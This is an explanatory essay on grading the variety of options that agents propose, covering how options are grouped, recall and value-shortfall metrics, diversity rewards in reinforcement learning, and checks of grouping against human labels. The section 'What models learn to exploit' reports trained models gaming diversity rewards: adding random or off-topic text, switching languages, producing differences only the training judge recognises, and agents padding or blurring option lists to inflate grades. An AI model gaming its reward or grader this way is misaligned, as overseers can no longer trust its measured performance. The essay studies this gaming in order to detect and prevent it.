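In voting theory, the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding "clones" should not help or hurt a candidate's side. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. Plurality voting fails this requirement because similar candidates split their supporters' votes. Tideman recalled running for class treasurer at 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

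The standard example in models of choice involves a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company paints some of its buses blue, about half of commuters should still drive. But a common model, the multinomial logit, keeps the ratio between driving and taking the red bus fixed. It gives the blue bus the same share as the red one, so the predicted share of commuters who drive falls from half to a third. One remedy is to group the buses first, then model the choice between driving and taking any bus.

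A false split in the reference set causes the same trouble for a grader. Suppose a sixth engineer proposes the rollback and the model judge mistakenly lists it as a new UNDO variant. Q's rollback matches both entries, so Q gets credit for both:

| Q's grade | Correct reference set | Rollback listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Option recall, variants | 36% | 42% |
| Option recall, strategies | 67% | 67% |
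| Recall weighted by times proposed | 50% | 52% |
| Recall with equal weight for each strategy | 39% | 42% |
| Recall weighted by value | 35% | 44% |
| Gettys score, best four variants | 59% | 76% |
| Value shortfall | 5 | 5 |

The Gettys score rises most because Q now has two ideas worth 80 points. Recall by strategy stays the same only because the judge put the extra rollback in UNDO. If the judge had created a new strategy for it, Q's recall would have risen to 5/7, or 71%. The value shortfall is the only measure in the table that passes without relying on any grouping.

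Near-duplicates make the difference between recall and shortfall clearer. Suppose the pool gains a slightly better version of the feature switch, worth 86. Adding it either leaves recall unchanged or increases the denominator by one, depending on a close call about whether the two switches are the same option. The shortfall of an agent that considered only the ordinary switch changes by one point, which is the difference in value between the two versions.

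### Putting the grouping inside the reward

So far the agents haven't known how the grader would count their options. Developers can also use a grouping during training, which changes the model.

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to a question and a checker scores them. Training then makes the better answers more likely. A common method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question by calculating its "advantage":

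advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

This kind of training tends to improve answers but reduce their variety, because the model keeps giving the kinds of answers that already work. To prevent this, three recent methods reward good answers that differ from the rest of the group.

**Uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning.** Hu and colleagues published this method in January 2026. A larger model from the same family as the one in training sorts eight answers by high-level strategy, and the method then divides each advantage by a power of the group's size:

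new advantage = advantage / f^α

Here f is the number of answers in the same group, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. Suppose six of the eight answers solve an equation with the quadratic formula, and five of those are right. Another factors the equation correctly, and the last draws a graph and gets it wrong. With α = 1, the advantages are:

| Answer | Ordinary advantage | New advantage |
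|---|---|---|
| Formula, right | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Factoring, right | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Formula, wrong | −1.73 | −0.29 |
| Graph, wrong | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The correct factoring answer now counts six times as much as each correct formula answer. But this weighting also reduces the penalty for a wrong answer that uses a common strategy. The failed graph is penalized six times as heavily as the failed use of the formula, which could discourage the model from trying strategies it hasn't yet mastered.

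Hu and colleagues measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, known as pass@k, and averaged it over a range of k. On AIME problems with up to 64 attempts, the original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.131, compared with 0.116 after ordinary training and 0.160 with the new method. Gains on physics and medicine were much smaller. On the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the new method and the original model tied at 0.291 with up to 256 attempts.

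**DARLING.** Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply an answer's quality by its diversity:

reward = quality × (number of other answers that differ from it) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of answers. They also rescale the diversity part to between 0 and 1. In their example, two of four jokes about programming use the same pun. Each of those differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining two jokes differ from everything else and have a diversity of 1. If all four jokes have a quality of 0.9, the rewards before rescaling are 0.6 for each of the similar jokes and 0.9 for each of the others.

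The table gives the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| | Win rate on general requests | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality reward only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The gain in quality is more convincing than the gain in diversity, since a separate model judged quality. For these general requests, Li and colleagues trained their diversity classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier. A model could therefore learn to produce differences that both classifiers recognize but people wouldn't care about.

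In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for the first store to check for a leather wallet and wants a single suggestion without the reasoning. Before training, a larger Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. Under the act test, they are the same option because both send the user to the same store.

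**A two-level reward.** Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, trained models to write programs for optimization problems such as planning the shortest delivery route. Their method, published in September 2026, rewards variety both between strategies and within them. The model chooses one of three strategies: handing the problem to a standard solver, writing a specialized exact algorithm, or searching for a good answer by trial and error (heuristic search). For each correct program,

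strategy reward = −log p / log N

where N is the number of correct programs and p is the share that use the same strategy. Within a strategy, the method groups programs by how long they take to run:

runtime reward = −log q / log(Nₛ / m), limited to between 0 and 1

where Nₛ is the number of correct programs using the strategy, q is the share of them in the same runtime group, and m is the minimum group size, set to 2. The runtime reward is zero if there is only one runtime group. The total bonus is 0.7 times the strategy reward plus 0.3 times the runtime reward.

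If eight of ten correct programs use a solver and two use heuristic search, the strategy reward is 0.10 for each solver program and 0.70 for each search program. If six of the solver programs have similar runtimes and the other two form a second group, the runtime reward is 0.21 for each of the six and 1 for each of the other two. The total bonus is about 0.13 for a program in the larger solver group, 0.37 for one in the smaller solver group and 0.49 for a search program. A correct program in the required format earns 5 points, so the bonus can't make up for a wrong answer.

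Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested each part on four sets of problems:

| Training reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.6% | 58.5% |
| With the strategy reward | 44.0% | 61.5% |
| With the runtime reward | 44.4% | 59.0% |
| With both | 45.6% | 62.3% |

The strategy reward seems to account for most of the gain with eight attempts. When the researchers varied the weights, every version that included this reward solved between 60.9% and 62.3%. The results for one attempt ranged from 43.0% to 45.6% with no clear pattern, so they provide little evidence about which part helps there.

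Runtime is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether two programs count as the same option, because programs that use the same idea can run at different speeds and programs that use different ideas can take the same time. Runtime is more useful as a training signal than as a rule for building a reference set.

### What models learn to exploit

Some evidence suggests that variety is worth rewarding. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, compared equally large sets of answers to maths problems. Sets that covered more approaches gave better results, even though their answers were equally good on average. But the researchers' attempts to train for variety went badly.

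They gave each correct answer a bonus that depended on the size n of its group, such as 1/n or 1/√n. One model judge formed the groups during training, and another, which agreed with human labels on 85% of pairs, measured the result. The table gives the average number of approaches found in 16 correct answers from a model with 3 billion parameters:

| | Judge used in training | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|
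| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Ordinary training | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

According to the separate judge, the model had fewer approaches after being rewarded for variety than after ordinary training. The decline was much smaller according to the judge used in training. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to produce differences that only the training judge recognized.

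The model trained with the 1/n bonus still solved 66.2% of competition problems within 32 attempts, compared with 64.4% for the model with ordinary training. Better results over many attempts therefore don't prove that a model uses more strategies. This weakens the pass@k evidence for uniqueness-aware training, although Hu and colleagues' comparison with human methods is more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues' study doesn't settle whether the other methods fail in the same way, because it used one small model and added the bonuses to a different training method.

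That method, called DIVER, normally rewards differences in wording or equations. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which introduced it, describes capping the bonus and giving none for wrong answers. These safeguards stop a model from trading correctness for variety, but it can still earn the bonus by varying the wording or equations of one correct approach. When Lee and colleagues examined a period of training in which the wording became more varied, 80.6% of the increase came from pairs of answers that used the same approach.

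Other models have padded their answers more openly. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that learned to solve a school maths problem correctly and then add random text to raise its diversity score. When the researchers reduced the bonus for text unrelated to the question, the model switched to superficially related padding. The problem didn't occur when a reward model scored the whole response instead of only the final answer. Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they rewarded unusual word sequences in maths answers. Their model switched languages or added comments about how hard the problem was.

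Zhang, Liu and colleagues anticipated two kinds of cheating. A model could label a solver program "heuristic search" to collect the bonus for a rare strategy, so they withhold the bonus if the label conflicts with the code. A model could also write slow programs to get unusual runtimes. They reran the programs and found no sign of this. On the hardest problems, 90% of the trained model's correct programs finished within 84.5 seconds, compared with 150.4 seconds for the original model.

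None of these experiments graded a list of alternatives for a practical decision, so this is a prediction. Under a fine grouping, an agent could raise its grade by padding its list with variants. Suppose Q adds nine proposals, to send 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of traffic to the new version. One matches an option already in the reference set. If the grader accepts the other eight as new variants, the set grows to 19 options, and Q has considered 13 of them. Q's recall rises from 36% to 68%, while P's falls from 45% to 26%, although P's list hasn't changed. The rule that merges alternatives differing only in details the agent can settle later would prevent most of this.

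Under a coarse grouping, an agent can raise its grade by being vague. It could write "undo the change, repair it, find a way round it, limit the damage, investigate, compensate people" and get credit for all six strategies. Directional matching allows this because the reference options are equally general. A mathematics checker would reject an answer that never reaches a result, but proposals have no equivalent automatic check. The grader can instead require each proposal to name something an engineer could start doing, and give credit for a strategy only when the proposal matches one of its variants, so that most of the list above would earn nothing.

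For the checkout, a sensible grade would report recall by strategy and value shortfall by variant. P would have a recall of 33% and a shortfall of 0, and Q would have a recall of 67% and a shortfall of 5. Adding the nine traffic proposals to Q's list would change neither of its numbers, since the list already includes LIMIT and none of the nine is likely to be worth more than 80. If developers train an agent on such a grade, they should use a different judge to evaluate the trained agent.

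## Checking a grouping and reporting it

P's and Q's grades are only as reliable as the grouping behind them, so the grader should compare that grouping with people's judgments before grading anyone. One procedure is:

1. Write the definition of sameness, with the shared facts and some example pairs. Include pairs that look alike but count as different.
2. Choose the pairs that people will label. For 20 proposals this can be all 190, which takes about an hour at 20 seconds each. Larger pools need a sample.
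3. Have at least two people label the pairs separately as "same", "different" or "unclear". Hide who or what wrote each proposal, so that nobody treats a senior engineer's idea more kindly than a model's.
4. Measure how well the labels agree, and discuss the pairs on which they don't.
5. If the definition caused the disagreements, revise it and label fresh pairs. A revision written to settle the old pairs will naturally do well on them.
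6. Run the automatic method with the final definition and compare its groups with people's labels.
7. Save the grouping with a date and a version number, and only then open the agents' lists.

The order of the last two steps matters because a grader who already knows that Q thought of closing the checkout may be more inclined to count it as a separate option. Good ideas that appear only in an agent's list can go into a later version.

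### Measuring agreement

Two people who label nearly every pair "different" will agree most of the time even if they never agree on a match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each gave out the same number of "same" labels at random. Here are two invented sets of 100 pairs, with the disagreements split evenly between the two people:

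| | Both say "same" | Both say "different" | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 3 | 87 | 10 | 90% | 0.32 |
| Pairs near the cut-off | 30 | 50 | 20 | 80% | 0.58 |

The random pairs have higher agreement but lower kappa. Kappa depends on the mix of pairs, so a report should give the share of matches alongside it.

The same problem comes up when the grader compares an automatic grouping with a human one. Suppose a judge is too strict with the checkout pool. It splits the five rollbacks into groups of two, two and one, and the three proposals to ship a fix into two and one. It also splits the pair of feature-switch proposals and the pair of proposals to find the cause first, and it wrongly groups "Take orders by phone" with "Close the checkout".

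The judge and the people agree that four pairs match and 173 differ. The judge reports one false match and misses 12 true ones.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy, also called the Rand index | Pairs on which both agree / all pairs | 177/190 = 0.93 |
| Pairwise precision | Correct matches / all matches the judge reports | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Pairwise recall | Correct matches / all true matches | 4/16 = 0.25 |
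| Fowlkes–Mallows index | √(precision × recall) | 0.45 |
| Adjusted Rand index | (Rand index − its chance value) / (1 − its chance value) | 0.36 |

The judge is right about 93% of pairs but misses three quarters of the true matches. It reports 15 options instead of 11, and the Chao1 estimate of the total rises from 17 to 25. Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, explains that the Rand index is close to 1 for almost any reasonable grouping, because most pairs belong to different groups. The Rand index is the only measure in his review that he advises against.

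The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance, usually with a model described in *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) that keeps the group sizes in both groupings and assigns the items at random. The people's groups contain 16 matching pairs and the judge's contain five, so by chance they would share an average of 16 × 5 / 190 = 0.42 pairs, which gives a Rand index of 0.894. The adjusted index is then (0.932 − 0.894) / (1 − 0.894) = 0.36. This is the same calculation as Cohen's kappa over all 190 pairs. The index averages 0 for unrelated groupings and can be negative, and *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) notes that its value depends on the chance model.

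*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) recommends the adjusted Rand index when the true groups are large and equal in size, and adjusted mutual information when sizes are uneven and some groups are small. Most pools of proposals have a few popular options and many rare ones, so adjusted mutual information usually suits them better. Bangash and colleagues used it in MuseScorer for this reason.

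None of these measures shows how much an error distorts the option count. If the only mistake is merging the phone orders with closing the checkout, the adjusted Rand index is 0.97, yet the Chao1 estimate falls by five. If the only mistake is splitting off two rollbacks on their own, the index is 0.70 and the estimate rises by nearly seven.

The grader should therefore also count whole groups, which is close to what Fränti recommends. The grader pairs each group with the group in the other grouping that shares the most members with it, then counts the groups left over. For the strict judge, five of its groups are left over and one of the people's options is missing, so it has 11 + 5 − 1 = 15 options where the people had 11.

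### Which pairs to label

In the earlier pool of 1,000 proposals, 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs match, so 200 random pairs would contain about two matches. Entity resolution, the task of finding database records that refer to the same person or company, has the same problem. In *Skyblocking for Entity Resolution* (2018), random samples were almost all non-matches, while samples chosen using similarity contained many more matches.

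A better sample has extra pairs from near the judge's cut-off, where mistakes are most likely. Suppose the judge gives every pair a probability and counts 0.5 or more as a match. People label 100 pairs from each of four bands:

| Judge's probability | Pairs in the band | "Same" among the 100 | Estimated matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 4,000 | 95 | 3,800 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 2,000 | 40 | 800 |
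| 0.2 to 0.5 | 4,000 | 10 | 400 |
| Below 0.2 | 489,500 | 0 | 0 |

The grader has to weight the bands by their size. Without weights, the judge's precision would appear to be 135/200, or 68%, but the correct estimate is 4,600/6,000, or 77%. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) develops a more efficient version of this idea, called importance sampling, and advises against using accuracy when matches are so rare.

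Recall is harder to estimate. It is 4,600/5,000, or 92%, if the lowest band contains no matches. But finding no matches in 100 labelled pairs from that band is compatible with a match rate of almost 3%, which would mean more than 14,000 missed matches and a recall of 24%. Labelling more pairs from that band improves the estimate very slowly.

Instead, the grader can adapt the earlier check on the embedding filter by having people, rather than the judge, search the whole pool for matches to 20 random proposals. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) uses a similar approach for patent data, sampling whole groups of records that belong together instead of single pairs.

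The grader also can't assume that a judge tested on a small pool will do as well on a large one. Without the embedding filter, the judge in the earlier example has 49% precision on the pool of 1,000, but with the same error rates it would have about 90% on the checkout pool. The patent researchers saw lower accuracy in practice than on benchmarks, where scores were nearly perfect, and *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) warns that precision on benchmark data is often close to 1 when precision on the whole dataset is much lower.

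### Asking experts for the odd one out

It can be hard to say how similar two texts are without another text for comparison. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) showed experts three texts at a time and asked which was the most different. Ten maths educators judged notes about what pupils had understood in a lesson, and seven English teachers judged feedback on pupils' essays. Teachers wrote some of the texts, and language models generated others.

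The researchers wrote the question with two maths experts and four English experts, and revised it after trying it on three to six samples. For the essays, they asked which feedback differed most in what it told the pupil to change, regardless of tone or length. A grader could write and test a question in the same way with two or three engineers before starting on the full set of pairs.

Nam and colleagues tested 36 automatic methods against the experts' 640 comparisons of maths notes and 458 of essay feedback. The table shows the average Hellinger distance between each method's probabilities for the odd one out and the experts' choices, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the maximum.

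| Method | Maths notes | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Giving each text a probability of one third | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model, which compares the themes of texts (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| Model judge (GPT-4.1) | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The embeddings did hardly better than guessing, and the model judge did best on both tasks. The gap on essays is smaller than it looks in the main comparison, which leaves out one embedding model's score of 0.415. The embedding model reached that score after the researchers kept only the two thirds of its embedding components that varied most between texts.

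For the maths notes, the average distance between an even guess and the experts' answers is 0.650, with a standard error of zero. This is exactly the distance when all the answers to a triplet name the same text, √(1 − √(1/3)), so practically every maths triplet had a unanimous answer. The most likely explanation is that only one expert judged each triplet, in which case the maths results can't show how often experts would have disagreed.

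The judge was much less useful on hard cases. On essay triplets the experts rated difficult, its distance was 0.56, compared with 0.46 for the embeddings, which were close to guessing. The judge was probably giving confident answers where the experts were split. Nam and colleagues recommend using model judges to reduce human review, not replace it.

GPT-4.1 agreed better with the experts when asked to choose the odd one out than when asked to score each pair for similarity (0.541 against 0.624 on the maths notes, where lower is better). Adding more background to the prompt barely changed the maths results and worsened the essay results, from 0.374 to 0.455. The checkout judge still needs the shared facts, but a grader should test any further details on labelled pairs before keeping them.

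The odd-one-out question forces an expert to pick one of three alternatives, whether they are three wordings of the rollback or three different options, such as a rollback, phone orders and compensation. The grader therefore can't use the answers to decide how much two alternatives can differ and still count as the same option.

Triplet judgments can also provide degrees of similarity. In an earlier version of the paper, Nam and colleagues scored each pair of texts by the share of its triplets in which the experts picked the third text as the odd one out. If a pair appears in ten triplets and the experts pick the third text in eight, the pair's similarity is 0.8. A grader could use these scores in Leinster and Cobbold's weighted count instead of choosing a figure like 0.5 arbitrarily. Random answers would give a score of one third, so the grader should rescale the scores first.

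### A check with 55 pairs

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) used a more direct check in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*. To measure how varied models' ideas are for solving practical problems with everyday objects, they needed an entailment model to group the ideas. Three annotators labelled 55 randomly chosen pairs of solution steps for entailment, and the majority decided each label.

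The kappas between the annotators were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.49, averaging 0.61, so people disagreed fairly often even on a yes-or-no question. The majority found entailment in 26 pairs and none in the other 29.

Of the six models tested, a small version of DeBERTa did best, matching the majority on 43 pairs (78%). GPT-4o matched it on 40 (73%) and a larger DeBERTa on 37 (67%). A second large DeBERTa and a model based on BART each matched it on 29 (53%), and one based on RoBERTa matched it on 26 (47%).

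A program that always answered "no" would also be right on 29 pairs, and one that always answered "yes" would be right on 26. The bottom three models may therefore have given the same answer every time. Separate precision and recall figures would have shown whether they did.

The top two models differ by only three pairs. With 55 pairs, a score of 78% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 66% to 87%, so the result doesn't show that the small entailment model is better than GPT-4o. Labeling 55 pairs is still worthwhile because it is enough to rule out the worst models.

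### Tests with known answers

The grader can also write pairs whose answers are clear in advance. Some are paraphrases that the method must merge, and others are near-misses that it must keep apart. For the checkout, the tests might include:

| Pair | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Roll back this morning's release" / "Put yesterday's build back up" | Same | Shared facts |
| "Ship a fix" / "Customers are furious, so patch the bug and deploy it" | Same | Ignoring reasons |
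| "Revert only the payment change" / "Revert everything except the payment change" | Different | Scope |
| "Close the checkout" / "Close the checkout if failures pass 15%" | Different | Conditions |
| "Use the backup payment provider" / "Don't use the backup payment provider" | Different | Negation |
| "Roll back this morning's release" / "Undo the change" | Unclear | Vague proposals |

None of the test pairs should appear as examples in the judge's prompt. Passing all 20 such tests is encouraging but still compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

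Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on the judge in *InnoGym*, their benchmark for how inventive AI agents are. An AI agent summarizes each solution, then a model scores how much two solutions differ on six aspects, from 0 to 4 each. The researchers rescale the total to 0–100. They took 50 programs from an existing dataset and compared each with two others that produce the same results. One had only superficial changes, such as renamed variables, and the other used a different algorithm.

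The superficial variants scored 1.00 on average and the different algorithms scored 9.75. The order is right, but 9.75 corresponds to only about two points out of a possible 24. Three graduate students also scored eight of the sets:

| Average difference from the original program | Judge | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial variant | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| Different algorithm | 15.63 | 16.66 |

The averages are very close, but the judge made mistakes on individual programs. The students saw some difference in six of the eight programs that supposedly used another algorithm, while the judge did in only four. For one of the two it missed, it gave the superficial variant a higher score. The judge and the students agreed on which program was more novel, or that neither was, in six of the eight sets.

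The students gave the other two "different" algorithms a score of 0, so the answer key may have been wrong about them. Before a grader counts a failed test against a judge, someone should check that people agree with the expected answer.

The researchers' second test, on published AI methods, shows why a cut-off doesn't carry over from one subject to another. Pairs of methods that take the same general approach scored 48.39 on average, about five times the average for different algorithms in the first test. A cut-off of 20 would separate methods that belong together in the second test and merge most of the different algorithms in the first.

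Another useful test is to change a proposal's style without changing its content. Nam and colleagues rewrote two maths notes in a more formal style. The notes' similarity scores rose by 17% to 82% with five embedding models, but changed by 5% or less with two model judges. They tried this on only one pair, but a grader could easily repeat it on 20 proposals.

### Regrouping to see what changes

A grouping can pass all these checks and still depend on choices that another careful grader would have made differently. To find out how much those choices matter, the grader can repeat the grouping at two levels, with two cut-offs and in several input orders. With ten random orders, this gives 40 groupings, which a program can produce quickly for a small pool.

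Suppose that for the checkout, a strict cut-off splits off two of the rollbacks, each into its own group, and a loose cut-off merges the phone orders with closing the checkout. The grader puts that merged option under LIMIT.

| Level | Cut-off | Options | Chao1 | P's recall | Q's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants | Strict | 13 | 23.7 | 38% | 31% |
| Variants | Loose | 10 | 12 | 50% | 40% |
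| Strategies | Strict | 6 | 6.25 | 33% | 67% |
| Strategies | Loose | 6 | 6.25 | 33% | 67% |

P scores higher on variants with either cut-off, and Q scores higher on strategies, as in the original comparison. So the ranking depends on the level but not on the cut-off. The value shortfall is 0 for P and 5 for Q throughout, provided the grader values each variant separately. The number of variants is less certain, since the estimated total ranges from 12 to about 24.

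If the method compares proposals with existing groups one at a time, the result can change with the order of the proposals, so each row of the table becomes a range. Large differences between orders usually come from a few vague proposals, and marking those as vague may be enough to remove the differences.

With 40 groupings available, a grader could also pick whichever one favours a particular agent. To prevent this, the grader should choose the main grouping in advance and use the others only to report the range.

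### Pairs on which people still disagree

When two informed people read the definition carefully and still disagree about whether two alternatives are the same option, the grader should first find out why. They may disagree about a fact, for example because only one of them knows that yesterday's build was also faulty. The grader can settle that using what was known when the agent decided. If they disagree over a difference the definition doesn't mention, the grader can add it to the definition.

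Other disagreements are about the level of detail, and clearer rules may not resolve them. The two assistants who sorted ideas for Bangash and colleagues followed the same published coding rules, yet one made far more groups than the other. The originality scores based on their groupings correlated at 0.72 to 0.79, depending on the scoring formula.

When a pair is disputed, marking it as such and calculating the results both ways is better than taking a majority vote, which gives a single answer but hides the dispute. This takes little work, since three disputed pairs give at most eight combinations.

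For example, the proposal to send only 10% of traffic to the new version could belong to LIMIT or UNDO. Recall by strategy is 33% for P and 67% for Q either way. But moving the proposal to UNDO leaves LIMIT with only one, which raises the Chao1 estimate for strategies from 6.25 to 8. The grader can report the two grades without further discussion and give the estimated total as "six to eight".

If the decision on a disputed pair changes which agent comes first, the report should call the ranking unresolved. Another labeller's vote wouldn't make the ranking much more certain.

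### What to report

Readers can't judge a grouping if they don't know how someone made it. In concept mapping, Qwaider and colleagues cite a review in which three quarters of studies described in detail how they merged ideas. They also cite a critic who found the reporting often too thin for readers to tell whether the final list represented the original ideas. A report on a reference set should include:

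- the question asked, and how many proposals came from each person or model
- the definition of sameness, the shared facts and the level used for each result
- the exact model, prompt, cut-off and grouping method
- how many pairs people labelled, how the grader chose them, and what share matched
- Cohen's kappa for the labellers, and pairwise precision and recall for the automatic method
- every original proposal with its group, including any that the grader removed or marked as vague
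- the number of options, how many appeared once or twice, and the range of estimates for the total
- each agent's grade at both levels, and whether the ranking held
- the disputed pairs, and the date and version of the grouping

The following table lists signs of trouble that a grader or reader can look for in these results.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Many singletons, still increasing as the pool grows | The method misses paraphrases, or the ideas really are varied | Compare a sample of singletons with the largest groups |
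| No singletons | Someone deleted them, or the method merges too much | Restore the original proposals and group them again |
| One very large group | False matches or vague proposals link different options | Read the two least similar members |
| High pair accuracy but too many options | Most pairs are different, so accuracy hides missed matches | Calculate pairwise recall |
| People agree with each other but not with the judge | The prompt lacks a fact that people know | Add the fact and test on fresh pairs |
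| The count changes with the input order | Vague proposals match several groups | Mark them as vague, or compare every pair |
| The estimated total changes a lot when one proposal moves | The pool is too small | Collect more proposals, or report only a range |
| Agents' ranks flip between levels | One agent searched more broadly and the other in more detail | Report both levels |
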